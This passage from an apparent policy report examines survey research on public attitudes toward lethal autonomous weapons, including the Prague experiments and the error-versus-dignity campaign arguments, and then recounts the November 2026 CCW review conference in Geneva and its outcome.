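Respondents everywhere agreed strongly with the principle, but they did not reject the system nearly as strongly. In Taiwan, respondents on average judged lethal autonomous weapons morally unacceptable but this autonomous system fairly appropriate. We cannot tell from the averages how many individuals gave both answers. The item's defensive wording may explain part of the gap. Support for the principle may also be inflated because people tend to agree with survey statements.

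Many respondents found the concrete case harder to judge. In France, 904 of the 1,000 respondents rated the statement about life and death, but only 674 rated the defence system. In the United States, the figures were 928 and 779. This fits Horowitz's suspicion that many people have no settled view of the weapons, even if they can readily judge the principle.

The principle still made some difference. Respondents who agreed with it more strongly tended to rate the fully autonomous system lower, and this link was about eight times as strong as the principle's link with support for all six military uses of AI taken together, though Jungherr and colleagues had not planned in advance to analyze that system alone. But whether respondents thought AI benefits society predicted their ratings of that system about four times as strongly as the principle did. This makes it harder to treat the stated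 principle as a dictate of conscience, because answers about an actual weapon depended more on general optimism about AI.

People may also state a principle because they think they should. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021) argue that some citizens privately support using chemical weapons but hide it for fear of disapproval, and that direct questions cannot separate them from sincere opponents. They used a list experiment, in which respondents say how many items on a list they support without saying which ones. Only some respondents' lists include the sensitive item, so the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who support it. The Prague studies of autonomous weapons have no comparable result. Pressure to conform is probably weaker in those studies, because autonomous weapons have no long-established prohibition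 and respondents answered online, where people are less inclined to give the answer that looks good.

### Smetana on surveys and norms

Smetana's statements about what surveys can reveal come from his research on nuclear weapons, where scholars have argued about a similar problem for longer. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some researchers attribute this to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using one would be wrong, while others attribute it to prudence about the consequences. Early studies of the taboo relied on archives and interviews with decision-makers. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, instead ran a survey experiment on the American public. They found that respondents had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and that their attitudes depended largely on the weapons' military usefulness. Horowitz modeled his study on theirs.

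Smetana and Wunderlich (2021) edited *Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics*, a forum in *International Studies Review* that brought together researchers from both traditions. They left open whether public attitudes, as opposed to elite views, are a meaningful measure of the nuclear taboo, and whether surveys can show that the aversion to nuclear use is weakening. If the taboo operates mainly among leaders, the public's willingness to accept a nuclear strike in some scenario does not prove that the taboo has gone.

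In his later work, Smetana is more confident in surveys, provided that the questions are specific and researchers repeat them. In *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, he and Onderco tested whether the Kremlin's nuclear threats after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine had made ordinary Russians more willing to accept nuclear use. Smetana told Charles University in an interview that they had expected this. They did not want to rely on general poll questions, so "we asked about very precise scenarios", including one in which Russia was losing. Aversion to nuclear use remained very high and had hardly changed since a similar study in 2021. Smetana stressed that this comparison was an important part of the findings.

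Research on autonomous weapons lacks that comparison. The 2022 American experiment and the later one in four countries show how far answers move when the facts of a scenario change, but they cannot show whether a norm against the weapons is growing or fading, because the researchers have not repeated the same experiment over time. The Russian result cannot show this either, because nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945 and most people can picture their consequences, whereas autonomous weapons are new and unfamiliar.

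Smetana and his co-authors are cautious about their null result on responsibility, and they also warn in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that political elites and soldiers may think differently from the general population about autonomous weapons. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, who wrote that paper, had reason to expect this, because their *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* found substantial differences of that kind for other weapons. If similar differences exist for autonomous weapons, even a perfect survey of the public would miss the views of diplomats and experts, which Human Rights Watch also counts as evidence of the public conscience.

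## What the findings mean for the campaign and the Geneva talks

Campaigners need public opposition to put pressure on governments, whether or not it counts in law, and how long it lasts may depend on which arguments persuaded people. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka expect warnings about unpredictable, indiscriminate weapons to mobilise people in the short run. But a campaign that relied on such warnings would be vulnerable if the weapons improved. They recommend balancing these warnings with the argument that automated killing is immoral in itself, and they think this mix would appeal to more people.

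### Error or dignity

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer had already urged campaigners to put human dignity first. They traced the emphasis on civilian deaths to the successful campaigns for treaties against anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which had presented those weapons as unable to tell a soldier from a civilian. The comparison has a weakness, because an ordinary landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, whereas engineers can improve a targeting program's ability to tell the two apart.

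Rosert and Sauer also have a moral reason for changing the emphasis. If the main complaint is that autonomous weapons endanger civilians, using them against soldiers seems acceptable. They reject this because soldiers have dignity too. The emphasis on civilians also makes it easier for governments to settle for less than a ban, for instance by allowing the weapons on the high seas, where there are few civilians.

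Critics reply that dignity is a vague idea and that it makes no difference to the dead who or what killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already rely on vague ideas, such as proportionality. They also argue that the difference matters to the society that does the killing, which may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has to carry the burden of having killed.

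Rosert and Sauer expected appeals to human dignity to work well with the public, whose reaction to the weapons they considered "mostly visceral". The Prague surveys support the substance of their argument better than the word "dignity", since respondents were more likely to call killing by a computer program less ethical than to call it less dignified. Campaigners would probably persuade more people by saying that only humans should decide to kill, which is the minimum that Rosert and Sauer mean by dignity.

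The dignity argument can also apply to weapons under human control. According to Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, the campaign warned in 2024 that remote platforms can "dehumanize" targets and reduce them to data points. If remote-controlled drones do this too, dehumanization is no reason to prefer them to autonomous ones.

No technical advance can refute the claim that machines should never decide to kill, but people may give other concerns more weight. In the American experiment, concern for dignity no longer predicted respondents' choices once the autonomous drone was the safer one for civilians. Putting dignity first may therefore help the consistency of the campaign's case more than its popularity. Neither paper tested campaign messages, so both sets of advice are extrapolations. A direct test would give some people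 the argument about error, others the moral argument and others both, and then tell everyone that the weapon had become more accurate than a human pilot.

Treaty supporters already combine the two kinds of argument. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ban on targeting people would apply however accurate the weapons became, while the ban on unpredictable systems would stop applying to any weapon that engineers made predictable. The ban on unpredictable systems therefore does not depend on the public continuing to fear errors.

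### Would the public accept a more accurate weapon?

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that regulations "may be unsustainable in the long run". If autonomous weapons prove better than human-operated ones at telling targets from civilians, they write, "the public will support them". They are more cautious in the article's introduction, where they say only that public demand for the weapons could grow.

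The experiment supports the cautious version. Respondents read one set of error rates, with no rival figures to compare. A real defence ministry would be vouching for its own weapon, and journalists and human rights groups might dispute which of the dead were civilians. Zwald and colleagues sensibly examined trust in such systems separately from support for using force, because someone can want the more accurate weapon and still disbelieve the army's figures. The Prague researchers could test whether the source affects responses by attributing the same error rates to an army, a UN body or an aid organisation.

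People would also learn about real weapons from particular disasters. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites research showing that people become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Its respondents read an error rate, but no account of a family killed by an error. When the researchers described a deadly strike in their 2022 study, greater autonomy lowered approval. One widely reported error could therefore outweigh a good overall record, at least for a time.

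Evidence on other weapons suggests that public support depends heavily, but not entirely, on accuracy. In *Too Brutal for War* (2026), Sukin and her co-authors asked Americans about military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected deaths had the strongest influence on support, but respondents also relied heavily on fixed ideas about types of weapon. If people form a fixed idea of "killer robots", a good safety record may not be enough to win their support.

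Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka give two reasons why regulation may be worthwhile even if their prediction is right. The technology may never outperform human decision-makers, and some of the public's aversion doesn't seem to depend on how well the weapons perform. Rapid progress in AI since their 2022 surveys weakens the first reason. The second is stronger, because some respondents refused even the much safer drone.

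### Wanting the weapons and wanting a treaty

The prediction also assumes that people who accept a weapon will oppose rules on it, which the experiment did not test. Someone can want their own side to have the best weapons available and still hope that every country will give them up.

*AI on the Battlefield*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, measured support for autonomous weapons and for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Respondents who learned that rivals or allies were already developing the weapons became more supportive of them, but competition from other countries did not affect support for cooperation. Fear of falling behind may therefore make people want the weapons without turning them against an agreement.

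This finding helps the campaign, because the strongest argument for building the weapons is usually that other countries will. It also fits the University of Maryland survey, in which most Americans still favoured a treaty after reading the case against it. But "cooperation" is easier to support than a ban with specific terms, and the study varied competition between countries, not the accuracy of the weapons. Nobody has yet shown whether people would still support a treaty if they saw evidence that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians. Testing this would be the most useful experiment for the diplomats, since the United States now argues in Geneva that the weapons could reduce civilian deaths.

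### The November 2026 conference

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts finished early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch called their final report "significantly watered down" but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026).

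The report called for responsible human command, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, and, where feasible, a way to deactivate the weapon. It also said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the ICRC complained that the experts had only restated general principles of the laws of war and had not agreed on what to prohibit. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on the conference documents.

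On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, urged the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol, which would bind the countries that joined it, within about a year. Others backed a protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding document, arguing that states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with the decision:

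| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal for 2028 | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The campaign itself counts 130 states that support a binding instrument.

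Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally to get around Russia's veto, as Stanciuc reported. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him.

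By his account, the treaty's supporters gave way step by step during the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

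The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. The GGE will examine how existing law applies to the weapons, how states can put that law into practice and whether they need to develop it further. It will also recommend the accord's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and it reports to the CCW's members in 2028.

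The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". It goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not just a list of elements for one. But they must agree by consensus on both the text and the recommendation about its legal form, so Russia or the United States can still prevent a binding protocol in 2028.

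### What public opinion can do when one state can block

Public opposition has not led governments to support a treaty. The table compares the 2018 Ipsos results with what governments wanted in November 2026. Several of the government positions come from Stanciuc's account of what two EU diplomats told Politico.

| Country | Public opposed (2018) | Government position (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
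| Turkey | 78% | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | 74% | Resisted binding rules |
| Germany | 72% | Preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol |
| Russia | 59% | Blocked negotiations |
| Great Britain | 54% | Resisted binding rules |
| United States | 52% | Proposed a non-binding document |
| Japan | 48% | Resisted binding rules |
| Brazil | 46% | Co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol within a year |
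| Israel | 41% | Resisted binding rules |

Among these nine countries, the two governments whose publics most opposed the weapons resisted binding rules, while Brazil, where opposition was weaker than in most of the others, helped lead the push for a treaty. The sample is small and the polls are eight years old, but this pattern would be surprising if public opinion strongly influenced governments on this subject. A likely explanation is that people tell pollsters they dislike the weapons but do not vote on that basis.

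Governments also have military reasons for their positions on a ban. Rosendorf's 2021 article, *Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots*, treats states' support as an anticipatory response to military innovation. On this view, how a government expects the weapons to help or harm it matters alongside public opinion.

Politicians may also judge weapons differently from the public. In 2024, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found gaps between British parliamentarians' and citizens' views on nuclear and chemical strikes. These findings cannot show which way politicians would differ from the public on autonomous weapons, or by how much, but they suggest that researchers should put the two-drone question to legislators and officers before inferring anything about policy from the public's answers.

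Within the CCW, public opinion would have to change the position of every government willing to block a treaty. Americans can lobby Congress and campaign in elections, but Russians have far fewer ways to influence their government, and their opposition to these weapons did not prevent its veto.

Public opinion could have more influence outside the CCW. When states in the CCW failed to agree on landmines and cluster munitions, like-minded states negotiated treaties elsewhere, as Rosert and Sauer recount. States could do the same for autonomous weapons without Russian or American consent, and voters could press a hesitant government, such as Germany's, to join. Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about the issue would have to leave the CCW.

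A treaty of this kind would bind only its members. 日本時事新聞 points out that if Japan joined a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States, it would accept limits that its neighbours did not. A protocol agreed within the CCW would have the same weakness if those countries stayed out.

Treaty supporters could still hope to make the weapons so disreputable that even countries outside the treaty would hesitate to use them. The Prague findings matter more for this strategy than for the Geneva talks, because it depends more on lasting public disapproval. An army outside the treaty could defend its use of autonomous weapons by publishing evidence that they killed fewer civilians than its piloted ones. In the American experiment, a modest advantage of that kind was enough to make most respondents prefer the autonomous drone.
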